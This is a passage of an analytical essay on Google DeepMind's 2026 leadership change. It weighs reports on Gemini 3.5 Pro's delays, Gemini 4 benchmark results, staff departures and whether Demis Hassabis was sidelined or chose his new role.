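The immediate reason was that the model did not code well enough. Two people told Cai that it lagged behind rivals in Google's internal tests. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* summarises a Bloomberg report that Google changed the training data in late June to improve the model's coding, with disappointing results. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded several candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash. A Pro model costs more to run than a Flash model, so it has to be clearly better, and every new Flash model made that harder.

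Employees and outside analysts mostly blamed the weakness on a decision about priorities. An engineer told Nolan that Google failed to prioritise coding in the summer of 2025, when it was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI's chatbot. In 李's *Gemini 3.5 Pro延迟发布、人才持续流失*, Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan similarly said that Google had put its resources into search and models that handle images and video, and had missed the first obviously valuable use for AI agents. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve at coding and said its teams were working on it.

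A shortage of computing power made it harder to catch up. Two of Cai's sources said that the shortage and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for coding. The shortage also helps explain why Flash improved while Pro did not. The Journal's sources said that changing a Flash model takes less computing power, so several teams could try different ideas at once.

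Four of Cai's sources also blamed bureaucracy for slow releases. According to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*, Bloomberg's sources said that layers of people had a say in each launch and that DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer product teams had overlapping coding projects. Google denied that it was moving too slowly.

Slow approvals are probably the weakest explanation for this delay. They can hold up a finished model, but Google withheld 3.5 Pro because of its test results. It also released several Flash models in the same months, presumably through much the same procedures. The overlapping coding projects are a more plausible cause, because they could have left too few engineers and chips to fix the model.

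### Departures, morale and the Pentagon contract

Six current and former employees told Axios in July that morale was low, and the report presented this as one reason for the delay, according to ETtoday's *Gemini 3.5 Pro為何遲遲未登場？* (2026). Google denied that morale had affected its model development. It said that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than nine in ten people offered an AI job had accepted.

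Both accounts could be accurate, because a departure rate doesn't depend on who leaves. Google lost Shazeer and Jumper in the same week of June. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold, also left for Anthropic. In a team of 4,000, four departures raise the rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Employees told Nolan that people left because rivals were offering a lot of money, some engineers wanted shares in a laboratory before it went public, and others were tired of being behind. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that people burn out. Google paid some staff large bonuses to stay.

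These departures can't explain much of the first missed deadline. Shazeer left in June, when 3.5 Pro was already supposed to be nearly finished. His absence could have slowed the repairs in July, but Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, warned against reading too much into the departures of a few famous people when thousands work on Gemini.

The dispute over military work was a separate source of discontent. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon in April, after dropping a public pledge about weapons and surveillance in February 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, while Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the limits in Google's contract "meaningless weasel words". In May a group of London staff began campaigning for union recognition. Google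 declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the UK's conciliation service.

Anonymous sources told Axios that departing employees often brought up the contract in exit interviews. Google denied that it had caused large-scale departures. Nobody has publicly linked the dispute to a particular setback in training 3.5 Pro. Other people told Axios that the real cause of low morale was the feeling of always being behind. If they are right, Google's problems with its models at least partly caused the low morale.

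### The Gemini 4 models

Google announced four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. The table gives the results for three of them, from the article about Argon and two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The cost is the average price of completing one task in the index, without launch discounts.

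| Model | First release | Score and position | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September, selected users | 53, level with GPT-6 Astra | $3.98 |
| Carbon | 28 October, selected users | 59, first | $7.76 |
| Neon | 18 November, public | 61, third | $6.44 |

Argon's figures come from an older version of the index. On the version that Artificial Analysis used for Carbon, Argon scored 50 and cost $7.68 per task, so Carbon scored nine points higher at almost the same cost. Neon then scored only one point higher than Carbon, but it was cheaper and took about 21 minutes per task instead of 36.

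Constantin reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) that Argon went on general release on 13 October and that Neon replaced it in the Gemini app five weeks later. The fourth model, Hydrogen, came out in mid-November, according to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026).

Three weeks after Carbon put Google in first place, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were both ahead of Neon. Even so, Google had risen from seventh among laboratories to third in about eleven weeks.

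The improvement in coding held up better. Carbon came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents. Neon scored 59 when the company tested it in November, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both scored 58. That is effectively a tie, but Neon cost $6.86 per task, compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

Some of Argon's gain came from guessing less often. On a test of factual knowledge it answered 50% of the questions correctly, down from 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and well below GPT-6 Astra's 63%. But when Argon did not know the answer it usually admitted it, and it gave a wrong answer in only 15% of those cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 51%. The score is roughly the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones:

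- Argon: 50 − (0.15 × 50) ≈ 42
- GPT-6 Astra: 63 − (0.51 × 37) ≈ 44

Artificial Analysis reported 42 and 43, so the two models finished almost level although GPT-6 Astra knew considerably more.

### How Google explains the gains

Google and Kavukcuoglu have stressed different causes. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google said Argon had scored above its usual trend because of more computing power and organisational investment. Google also said that using AI in its own work had not significantly sped up its AI progress. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

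Kavukcuoglu gave AI more of the credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next models, a more limited version than the fully automatic one Brin has reportedly promoted. Kavukcuoglu also mentioned Google's own chips and its heavy spending on AI, according to Qué!'s *Google lo admite* (2026).

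The two explanations may apply to different models. Google's October statement was about Argon, whereas Kavukcuoglu spoke after Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon had come out. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's engineers submitted over 35% more agent-written code when they used Argon, and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. That could have sped up work on the later models. Kavukcuoglu may also have given too much credit to a method that investors and recruits find exciting, since more code does not necessarily mean a better model.

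"Organisational investment" might mean hiring, moving people to coding, or the August reorganisation itself. If it means the reorganisation, Google was giving the change of leadership some of the credit.

### Whether the change of leader explains the recovery

Although Google fell behind under Hassabis, much of the work on Argon probably took place while he was still chief executive. Google had said before August that it was already training Gemini 4. Argon appeared 56 days after Kavukcuoglu took over on 5 August, which is a short time in which to train, refine and test a frontier model.

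The work on coding also began before the new arrangement. Google had been moving researchers and computing power to it since the start of 2026, according to the Journal. The Information reported that by April the company had a special team for it, with Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved. Flash releases sped up before the new arrangement could have had much effect. Google released 3.6 Flash nine weeks after 3.5 Flash, and 3.7 Flash followed about three weeks later, roughly a week after Kavukcuoglu's promotion.

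Kavukcuoglu had also supervised the models for more than a year before he took over the laboratory. If he gets credit for the recovery with Gemini 4, he should also get some of the blame for the delay of 3.5 Pro.

The better argument for a leadership effect rests on decisions that one person can make quickly. Cai's sources complained of disagreements among many project leaders, and after 5 August there were fewer leaders and one of them had the final say. Kavukcuoglu could have dropped 3.5 Pro, moved its chips and engineers to Gemini 4, and cut the number of people who had to approve a launch. Such changes would probably have affected Argon less than Carbon and Neon, which came out 12 and 15 weeks after his promotion.

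Google would probably have recovered somewhat under any leader. It had already led the rankings in November and February, and the leading laboratories overtake one another every few weeks. Companies tend to change leaders when results are unusually bad, and such results often improve anyway. Google's rivals were also releasing models faster. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days.

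On balance, the change of leader probably explains little of Argon's score and perhaps some of the pace that followed. Google could settle much of this with records that it does not appear to have published. The most useful would be the dates of Argon's training and the amount of computing power it took. Suppose that the scores of Google's earlier models, all on the same tests, roughly follow

S = a + b log₁₀ C

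where S is the score, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants estimated from those models. A model trained with ten times as much computing power should then score b points higher. If Argon is close to the line, computing power is enough to explain its result. If it is well above the line, something else helped, such as better data, better methods or better management.

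Dated test scores for unfinished versions of Gemini 4 would help to separate those explanations. A steady rise from June to September would count against a leadership effect, while a jump in the weeks after 5 August would support one, especially if Google's records showed that Kavukcuoglu had just given the project more chips. It would also help to know who abandoned 3.5 Pro, and whether they did so in July, under the old arrangement, or in mid-August, under the new one.

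Google could test Kavukcuoglu's explanation by giving similar research tasks to teams with and without AI agents and comparing how much each team improved a model. Outsiders will have to wait for a model that Google starts and finishes under his leadership, and they would need to know how much computing power it took before crediting him.

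## The case that Hassabis was sidelined

A company sidelines an executive when other people decide to reduce his authority, even if he gets a grander title. Companies often use such titles to soften a demotion. An executive who gives up the same authority because he wants to hasn't been sidelined, even if some of his colleagues are glad to see him go.

Much of the press coverage has hinted that this happened to Hassabis without setting out an argument. A full argument would need roughly these premises:

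1. Google's models were late.
2. Senior people at Google held Hassabis responsible, or thought him wrong for the job.
3. His authority shrank.
4. He would have kept it if those people had been satisfied.

The last premise is the hardest to establish, because a chief executive who missed a deadline, annoyed his superiors and lost his powers in the same summer could still have asked to step down.

The "or" in the premise about senior people allows two different arguments. In one, Google punished Hassabis for the delay. In the other, his superiors thought he was the wrong person to run Google DeepMind, and might have thought so even if every model had arrived on time.

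### Late models and lost authority

Gemini 3.5 Pro was late when Pichai announced the new roles. According to InternetUA, a Google spokesperson told The Guardian that the change had nothing to do with Gemini's performance and that Hassabis had been considering it for a long time. A company would probably say this whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence.

Hassabis also clearly lost authority, because Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on the unit's major decisions. It is less clear who reduced his authority. The 2023 handover of Gemini to his deputies, which two people described to Cai, sounds like his own decision.

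Reuters reported that Kavukcuoglu became chief AI architect in June 2025. The appointment is probably the best evidence that someone other than Hassabis reduced his authority before August 2026, because Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu a direct line that bypassed Hassabis. But it came a year before Google missed its date for 3.5 Pro, so Pichai can't have meant it as punishment for the delay.

Google DeepMind also broke up its separate AlphaFold team in July 2026, according to 机器之心's *最新爆料：哈萨比斯竟然也想走，但谷歌怕了……* (2026). Over the previous year, most of the AlphaFold papers' authors had moved to other projects, including Gemini, code generation, enzyme design and nuclear fusion, and some had gone to Isomorphic. Google DeepMind said it was turning from individual scientific problems to general models that could speed up science as a whole.

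Hassabis was still chief executive in July and may have approved the decision himself. Isomorphic, which he also runs, gained some of the staff. The decision may therefore not have been a defeat for him, even though the team's work won him the Nobel Prize.

### Reported frustration among executives

The most direct claim in the press is that Google executives had become frustrated with Hassabis. OODA Loop printed it in a one-line description of a longer article, beneath its own summary of the Financial Times's reporting. The same line calls the change "a seismic shift" that had been in the works for months, and SmarterX, an AI education company, quotes that phrase from the Financial Times. The claim about frustration almost certainly comes from the newspaper too, so the newsletters that repeat it do not independently confirm it.

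The Financial Times's dozen sources, who included current and former staff, were for the whole article. OODA Loop doesn't say how many of them described the frustration, which executives were frustrated, or what their complaint was. A senior vice president who reports to Pichai could know about it directly, while a former engineer would probably have heard about it secondhand. "Frustrated" could also describe an executive who wanted Hassabis to answer emails faster or one who wanted him to leave.

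Two other reports make it more likely that some people at Google were dissatisfied. An executive told Albergotti that people at Google felt the new leadership would speed up AI development. Albergotti added that Hassabis had not been focused on the part of the company most closely tied to its standing in the AI race. The senior people in Google Cloud who cheered Kavukcuoglu's takeover evidently preferred him too. But they could have welcomed the decision without having asked for it. Neither report describes Pichai as dissatisfied, and his opinion mattered most because he made the appointments.

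The remaining reports are weaker because they rest on suspicion, not on accounts from people who witnessed a falling-out. Parmy Olson wrote in Bloomberg that people close to DeepMind "suspect a fallout between the top brass", as quoted in The Week's *Google*. They also suspected that Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred Hassabis, according to The Next Web, which called this informed speculation.

The Verge article *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup* (Field, 2026) quotes an AI industry source who agreed with "everyone's read" that Hassabis had lost influence. The source works with AI laboratories but was repeating a common opinion and did not describe anything seen inside Google.

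### Science before revenue

Some executives may have had older reasons to doubt Hassabis. Dastin (2025), in *Google’s top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the “prosaic”*, a Reuters special report, drew on interviews with more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors, and with dozens of other people from Alphabet and the technology industry. Many of them said that Hassabis put science ahead of making money for Google. The examples include these:

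- Three people said he made winning a Nobel Prize one of DeepMind's business objectives, and told staff to look for problems big enough to earn one.
- Around 2019 OpenAI proposed that if either laboratory came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together. Four people said Hassabis declined.
- DeepMind spent years trying to apply AI to financial trading, at first in talks with the asset manager BlackRock. More than 20 researchers and engineers worked on the project, and in simulations their system sometimes beat the market. Staff were surprised that Hassabis did not make it a priority, and it eventually faded away.
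- Before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in 2016, Hassabis promised the winner $1 million without first getting Google's approval. Alphabet's finance staff had to find the money in a hurry.

Google replied that a Nobel had never been an end in itself, and Hassabis's allies denied that he neglected the business. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said he cared about the long term but was also "delivering on the short term". She had a reasonable case in 2025. That September, Google's new image editor, Nano Banana, brought 13 million first-time users to the Gemini app in four days.

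Many of Dastin's sources had worked with Hassabis, so they were better placed to describe what he did than to know what Pichai thought of it. Most of the four examples also date from before April 2023, when Pichai gave Hassabis a much bigger job. Either Pichai did not know about them, which is hard to believe of the $1 million prize, or he did not think they disqualified Hassabis. The refusal of OpenAI's offer was not clearly a mistake, since accepting it might have forced Google to share its best technology with a future competitor.

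Hassabis had also kept his job after openly disagreeing with Alphabet's leaders. After Google reorganised itself as Alphabet in 2015, he wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, but he lost the argument. The executives who opposed the idea included Ruth Porat, now Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, according to three people.

Reuters published the report on 13 November 2025, five days before Gemini 3 came out and in a month when Alphabet's shares reached a record high. People were therefore complaining about his priorities while Google's AI was doing well. This helps the argument that his superiors thought him wrong for the job, which does not depend on a model being late. But Google had tolerated his priorities for more than ten years, so they cannot by themselves explain why he gave up the job in August 2026.

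### What employees said about his leadership

The three current employees and one former employee Nolan interviewed complained instead that Hassabis was hardly ever there. An engineer had never seen him walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini. The former employee called him "known but not seen" and said he did not inspire people the way Amodei did at Anthropic.

Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, regularly visited Mountain View and worked across both time zones. Both descriptions can be true, because a chief executive can be in the building most days without visiting the Gemini teams, particularly if he has handed Gemini to someone else. An engineer in California would also see less of him than one in London, and Nolan does not say which office this engineer works in.

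Four people are a very small sample of a unit with thousands of staff, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The four could describe morale and who was around, but none claimed to have heard the discussions between Pichai and Hassabis.

One engineer told Nolan that some colleagues wondered whether Hassabis's role as chair would end with him leaving the company. The engineer was relaying other people's worry and did not claim that anyone had planned such an exit. Hassabis was still chair in early December, but four months is too short to show that the worry was mistaken.

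Another engineer said that when something at Google performs badly, the company usually responds with a big reorganisation and moves computing power and priorities around. If so, Pichai may have changed the leadership to speed up Gemini, without blaming Hassabis. That would still count as sidelining if the decision was Pichai's, even without any dissatisfaction with Hassabis.

### World models and coding

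Some outsiders think Hassabis cared about the wrong kind of AI for the competition Google was in. They usually mention world models, AI systems that learn to predict how an environment will change, such as what a robot will see if it turns left. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote on X that Google had to catch up in coding to be competitive. He thought Hassabis considered research such as world models more important to his long-term goal, Axios reported.

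Malik Ahmed Khan, the Morningstar analyst, made a similar point in 李's article. He said that Hassabis had focused heavily on world models, health projects and models that handle images and video, and that under Kavukcuoglu, improving language models would be the clear way forward. Google answered that reaching AGI depended on agents, coding, robotics and world models, and that it had set up an internal team called Code Strike to improve its coding.

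Hassabis does seem to believe in world models, since he has said that an AGI would have to understand the physical world. But the critics have not shown that this belief took staff or chips away from coding. The engineer who described the neglect of coding to Nolan blamed Google's preoccupation with search and chatbots instead. Those are commercial goals, and Google spent that summer defending search, its biggest business, so the neglect of coding seems a poor reason to blame Hassabis for caring too little about business.

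Records of how many TPUs each project used in 2025 would help settle this. A large share for world models and a small one for coding would support Shipper. The records would also need to show who set the shares, since Hassabis did not control Google's whole supply.

### The objection from Kavukcuoglu's promotion

The idea that Google punished Hassabis for the late models has a serious problem. If Cai's five sources are right, Kavukcuoglu had already supervised model development for more than a year. That period includes all three events for which someone might deserve blame: the neglect of coding in the summer of 2025, the loss of Gemini 3's lead over the following winter, and the missed dates for 3.5 Pro. A source also told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases.

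Kavukcuoglu was the person responsible for Gemini's schedule, and Pichai promoted him, which counts against the idea that Pichai was punishing Hassabis for the delays. The staff complaints weaken that idea further, because the less time Hassabis spent on Gemini, the less he can have had to do with its delays.

A defender of the sidelining account could answer that a chief executive is responsible for all of his unit's work, including what he delegates. Companies do sometimes replace a leader and promote a deputy who shares the blame, because the deputy knows the work. But Pichai, as one of Kavukcuoglu's two bosses, must have known who was supervising the models, and he had more reason than most chief executives to look beyond the unit's formal head when assigning blame.

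A more promising argument is that the complaint was about Hassabis's priorities rather than Gemini's lateness. Hassabis had delegated Gemini, but as chief executive he could still influence how much of the unit's talent and computing power it received. On this view, Kavukcuoglu might have been running a project that never got enough of either, and Pichai promoted him to remove that obstacle. But Gemini was reportedly already crowding out other research, and disagreements among its own project leaders had helped leave coding short of resources.

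The most convincing of these replies is that the complaint may instead have been about commercial focus. Kavukcuoglu already had the closer relationship with Google Cloud, and the people who welcomed his promotion expected Gemini to become more useful for products. Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, also told 李 that Google was putting execution first. If Pichai wanted someone who would turn research into products, he could reasonably have chosen Kavukcuoglu despite the late model. The missed deadline would have been only a small part of deciding which man was better suited to the next few years.

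The objection also leaves open the possibility that senior people complained about Hassabis's absence. They might reasonably want the head of Google's most important AI unit to spend his days on its most important product. But if he stayed away because he had lost interest in managing Gemini, his choice came before their frustration, and they may have asked him only to give up a job he had mostly stopped doing. Describing that simply as other people taking his authority away would be misleading.

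### Whether he would have kept the job

Showing that Google sidelined Hassabis would require evidence that he wanted to stay, and there is very little. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody had pushed him out, and Hassabis wrote in his memo to staff that he had decided to hand over his duties. People close to him have a reason to protect his reputation, and departing executives often describe the decision as their own. This makes these accounts less reliable, but it isn't evidence that he wanted to stay.

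The rumour that 机器之心 passed on would count against the sidelining account. An organisation called Pathfounders reported that Hassabis had wanted to leave Google along with Dean. According to its unnamed industry sources, Google feared that its shares would collapse and persuaded him to become chair so that he could leave quietly later. If this is true, Hassabis would not have stayed as chief executive however pleased Google was with him. The sourcing is too thin to rely on, and neither Google nor Hassabis appears to have confirmed any of it.

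The Pentagon contract is another possible cause. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog The Midas Project, told Field that it may have contributed to both Hassabis's change of role and Dean's departure. Hassabis signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, so he might have lost influence by opposing the contract, or given up management because he did not want to be responsible for it. But this is a guess for now, because Field quotes several public objections by Dean to military uses of AI and none by Hassabis to this contract.

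That leaves timing, which is what makes the sidelining account so easy to believe. Bayes' rule gives a way to see how much the timing is worth:

odds after = odds before × P(timing, if sidelined) / P(timing, if he chose)

Suppose that Hassabis chose to go and was equally likely to decide at any point in the year before 5 August 2026. Gemini 3.5 Pro was overdue for only about the last five weeks of that year, so the chance of an announcement in that period was roughly one in ten. Now suppose instead that Google sidelined him and was certain to do so in those weeks. The announcement was then about ten times as likely to come when it did, so its timing multiplies the odds that Google sidelined him by about ten.

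The timing is much weaker evidence if the coincidence is that Google was behind its rivals, rather than late with a model. Google was behind for more than half of that year, so the timing then multiplies the odds of sidelining by less than two. This description seems fairer, because if the change had been planned for months, as the Financial Times's reporting suggests, the planning probably began before Google missed its June date. But a chief executive who could pick any date would probably avoid one that made him look responsible for a failure, so the timing is somewhat better evidence of sidelining than the lower figure implies.

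The premises about late models and lost authority are well supported. Some senior people at Google probably also thought Kavukcuoglu would do the job better, although everyone who has said so is anonymous and nobody has shown that Pichai agreed. The claim that they blamed Hassabis for the delay rests mostly on timing, and Kavukcuoglu's promotion makes it doubtful. The claim that Hassabis would otherwise have kept the job rests almost entirely on timing. An account of who first proposed the new role, and when, would be much better evidence, but none appears to be public. The case would be strong if such an account showed that Pichai raised the idea in the spring of 2026 and Hassabis resisted.

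## The case that Hassabis chose the role

Hassabis chose his new role if he preferred it to the old one and could have kept the old one. An executive who learns that his job is ending and then picks the most attractive post still on offer has made a choice, but not this one. The argument therefore needs three premises:

1. Hassabis wanted a role of this kind before Google's models ran late in June 2026.
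2. The new role gives him what he wanted.
3. Pichai would have let him stay on as chief executive.

The date in the first premise matters because people often discover a taste for other work once their job is in trouble.

### The wording of the memos

The usual evidence that Hassabis chose the role freely is the pair of memos that he and Pichai sent to staff on 5 August. Hassabis wrote, "I've decided that now is the right time" to hand over his daily duties. Strictly, he claimed only to have decided when to hand them over, and he did not tell staff who had first suggested it. He could have written that sentence honestly even if Pichai had told him in the spring that he would have to go by the end of the year.

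Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had been "long discussing" a role that would give Hassabis time for AGI. This suggests that the talks began well before August and perhaps before June. But "long" could mean three months or two years, and Pichai did not say which of them had raised the subject. They may at first have discussed an extra role that Hassabis would take on while still running the laboratory. Pichai's phrase "full attention" counts against that, though he can't have meant it literally, since Hassabis kept his job at Isomorphic.

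Before he mentioned Hassabis's wishes, Pichai told staff that Google had to speed up its AI work and stay at the frontier. He presented the new arrangement as a way to do that as well as to shape AGI. Even on a friendly reading, the change was partly for Google's benefit.

Hassabis said his reason was that AGI was close. Two people familiar with his thinking gave Albergotti a different reason, that he struggled to get satisfaction from being a technology executive. Both may be true. The memo doesn't mention the second reason, but that proves little, because few chief executives would tell thousands of employees that running their laboratory had become unrewarding.

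### How much official statements are worth

Companies write friendly memos for forced exits as well as willing ones, because kind words are easy to write and a public quarrel can hurt recruitment, the share price and the executive's next career. A friendly memo is therefore only weak evidence that an executive chose to leave. If friendly memos accompanied 98% of willing exits and 90% of forced ones, then by Bayes' rule the memo would multiply the odds of a free choice by 98/90, or about 1.09, raising an even chance to 52%. A cold memo would have been much stronger evidence of a forced exit, because companies rarely send one when an executive leaves happily.

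In August 2019, DeepMind announced that another of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman, was going on leave and called the decision mutual, whereas Bloomberg reported that he had been "placed on leave", according to Business Insider's *The cofounder of Google's AI company DeepMind hit back at 'speculation'* (2019). Suleyman tweeted that he was taking a break to recharge. These accounts could all be true, since DeepMind could have proposed the leave and Suleyman agreed to it. We can't tell from the phrase "long discussing" who first suggested Hassabis's role, just as readers in 2019 couldn't tell from "mutual" who first suggested Suleyman's leave.

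The technology writer John Gruber (2026) counted the word "momentum" in three of Pichai's 30 sentences and in the headline, and thought Pichai was protesting too much. That is a fair point about Google's nervousness, but it has little bearing on what Hassabis wanted, because a company that had fallen behind would try to sound confident whoever had proposed the change.

### What he wanted before the models were late

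Hassabis's earlier remarks are better evidence because he made them before anyone had to explain his exit. In 2022 he told the mathematician Hannah Fry on DeepMind's podcast that as AGI came near, it might be best to pause work on improving the systems' performance and study them closely, with help from leading mathematicians and scientists. In August 2025 he told The Guardian that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory longer and done more work like AlphaFold.

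Both remarks concern how laboratories should behave, and neither mentions giving up his job. A chief executive is arguably better placed than an adviser to act on them. Still, they show that he had long thought the last stage before AGI required something other than faster releases.

Hassabis's interest in the wider effects of AI also predates the delay. He told Fortune (2026) in April that decisions about the use, deployment and ethics of AI needed a global perspective. In a conversation with Hassabis for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Manyika described Hassabis's ultimate goal as using AI to solve scientific problems and understand "the deepest mysteries of the universe". Manyika is a senior colleague and sympathetic to Hassabis, but he was not defending a change of job.

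The most direct evidence about dates comes from Albergotti's two sources, who said the departure had been at least a year in the making. It would then have begun in August 2025 or earlier, before Gemini 3's success and long before Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its date. However, "in the making" could describe the gradual handover of Gemini, during which Hassabis may have had no plan for a new post and still intended to remain in charge.

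Albergotti also interviewed Hassabis in June, and felt that something had changed. Google had reorganised to release products faster, and some, such as the research assistant NotebookLM, were doing very well, but Hassabis "seemed uninterested in talking about that stuff". Albergotti published this impression only after the announcement, when its significance was easy to see. Hassabis may also have avoided the subject for the ordinary reason that his flagship model was about to miss its date. Also in June, Semafor reported him defending Google's ability to attract researchers in a "ferociously competitive" market, as any chief executive would.

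Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, may be the best outside judge of his ambitions. Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) reports that Mallaby's book, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, beginning around the time ChatGPT appeared, and on interviews with rivals and an estranged co-founder. This gives some weight to Mallaby's opinion that an existing arrangement became official in August. But much of what Mallaby knows came from Hassabis, and knowing Hassabis's ambitions well does not reveal what he and Pichai said to each other in private.

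### Signs that he enjoyed the old job

In early 2026, Hassabis did not sound as if he wanted to leave his job. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a February interview in which he called Google DeepMind the company's "engine room" and compared it to a nuclear power plant plugged into Search, YouTube and Chrome. He was pleased that Google was again taking calculated risks and releasing products quickly, and said, "We've really got into our groove."

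That enthusiasm counts against the claim that he already wanted to leave management, but the phrase about the engine room is weaker evidence than it looks. Hassabis used it again in his August memo, to describe a past achievement, on the day he gave up running the laboratory. He could evidently be proud of the laboratory's role in Google without wanting to keep managing it. In February he had also described commercial success as a stepping stone to scientific progress, including cheap energy from fusion and a transformation of medicine.

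His liking for competition is harder to explain away. According to Fortune's April article, he had said that he liked nothing better than a commercial battle, and he responded "This is war" when ChatGPT came out ahead of Gemini. These remarks do not fit well with the picture of a scientist stuck in an executive's job. He may have enjoyed the race while Google was catching up and tired of it later. His wish to leave would then be recent, and the delays might have contributed to it after all.

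Hassabis also liked managing researchers. In a Fortune profile in January, he talked about encouraging his staff's creativity and joked that he loved managing "high-maintenance geniuses" (Sen, 2026, *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*). Managing scientists is only part of the job, though, and probably the part he would have missed most. The same profile portrayed him as more of a scientist-philosopher than a corporate executive.

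Hassabis long tried to protect DeepMind's independence, so it would also be odd for him to want an arrangement in which nobody succeeded him as chief executive and several teams moved into Google's corporate structure. In 2014 he turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg and sold to Google (Fortune, 2026), then spent years trying to free the laboratory from corporate control (Reuters, 2025). He may have regarded that fight as lost after 2021, or he may have wanted the new post and merely accepted what Pichai did with the old one.

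### How well the role fits what he wanted

If Hassabis wanted more time, the new role gave it to him. He no longer has to supervise the Gemini app or answer for a model's release date, and he can spend those hours on AGI policy and Isomorphic. Albergotti wrote that Isomorphic was the subject that had recently made him most animated. Hassabis already ran that company, and the August change removed the much larger job that competed with it for his time.

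The role is a poor fit if Hassabis wanted to do more AI research. Some press coverage has called it research-focused, and Axios wrote that it would let him concentrate more on the scientific side of AI development. eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026) instead described a role more focused on "long-term strategy". That is closer to the account of an Alphabet spokesperson, who told Cai that Hassabis would explore research and strategy related to AGI's effects on society.

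In that statement, "research" covers questions such as which jobs AGI would replace, how governments should test it and who should control it. Studying them requires economists, political contacts and time to write. Research on the models means choosing what to train, assigning chips to experiments and deciding which results to pursue. Pichai gave "Frontier AI research" to Kavukcuoglu, and Hassabis can only advise on it.

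The role also leaves out some of the science Hassabis is said to love. Albergotti named new materials among Hassabis's passions, along with curing diseases and preventing AI from accidentally causing a catastrophe. Hassabis is in charge of Isomorphic, which handles drug design, but Google DeepMind's materials research presumably falls under Kavukcuoglu.

This premise is hardest to reconcile with the aim of preventing a catastrophe. If AGI is a few years away and Hassabis worries about how companies will build it, giving up control of a leading laboratory seems a strange response. A chief executive can delay a model or move researchers to safety work, which an adviser can only recommend. Hassabis also described his aim more modestly than Pichai, who wrote of "actively shaping" the future of AGI, while Hassabis hoped to "help influence what is to come to the best of my ability".

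Hassabis could answer that he was giving up less than it appears, because other people were already running Gemini and Pichai could overrule him on anything important. Governments might also listen more readily to someone who is not racing to release the next model. But he was still chief executive when he published his plan for a US standards body in July, and he had briefed governments on it for months, so the old job had not kept him out of the debate. It probably left him less time for it, and perhaps made him less credible when he asked competitors to slow down.

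Hassabis's earlier remarks suggest that he wanted to work partly on AGI policy and drug design and partly as an AI scientist again. The new role seems a good fit for the policy and drug design work, but a disappointing one for doing AI science himself.

### Whether he could have stayed

No public account describes Pichai offering or refusing to keep Hassabis as chief executive. Albergotti's sources said that nobody pushed him out against his will. That rules out a dismissal he resisted, but not a conversation in which Pichai made clear that he wanted a change and Hassabis, already tired of the job, agreed.

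A further difficulty is that "the old job" could mean either the job as Hassabis had been doing it, travelling, speaking and working on Isomorphic while Kavukcuoglu ran the models, or full-time management of Google's most important AI products. Pichai might have been happy to keep a chief executive who managed the products full-time, but unwilling to keep one who worked as Hassabis had. If Pichai told him so, and Hassabis took the new role because he did not want to spend his days on Gemini, both accounts of the change would be partly right. He would have preferred the new role to full-time management, but lost the arrangement he had chosen.

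Pichai had reasons to want someone more involved. Albergotti reported that Alphabet's revenue had risen 24% to $120 billion, according to its July results, but that record capital spending had pushed its free cash flow (cash left over after investment) below zero for the first time since the company went public in 2004. A company spending on that scale needs products that earn the money back. The frustrated executives in the Financial Times's report thought Hassabis paid too little attention to making money and particularly disliked his decision to release AlphaFold freely, according to SynBioBeta's *Demis Hassabis Addresses Speculations Amid Transition at Google DeepMind*.

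If executives still held the release of AlphaFold against Hassabis, they objected to something he was never likely to change. But the disagreement also gives him a motive to leave, since a scientist whose proudest decision annoys his colleagues may well prefer a post where he no longer has to justify it to them. The report of their complaint therefore fits a free choice about as well as a demotion, and it cannot show whether Pichai would have let him stay.

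### His decision to remain at Alphabet

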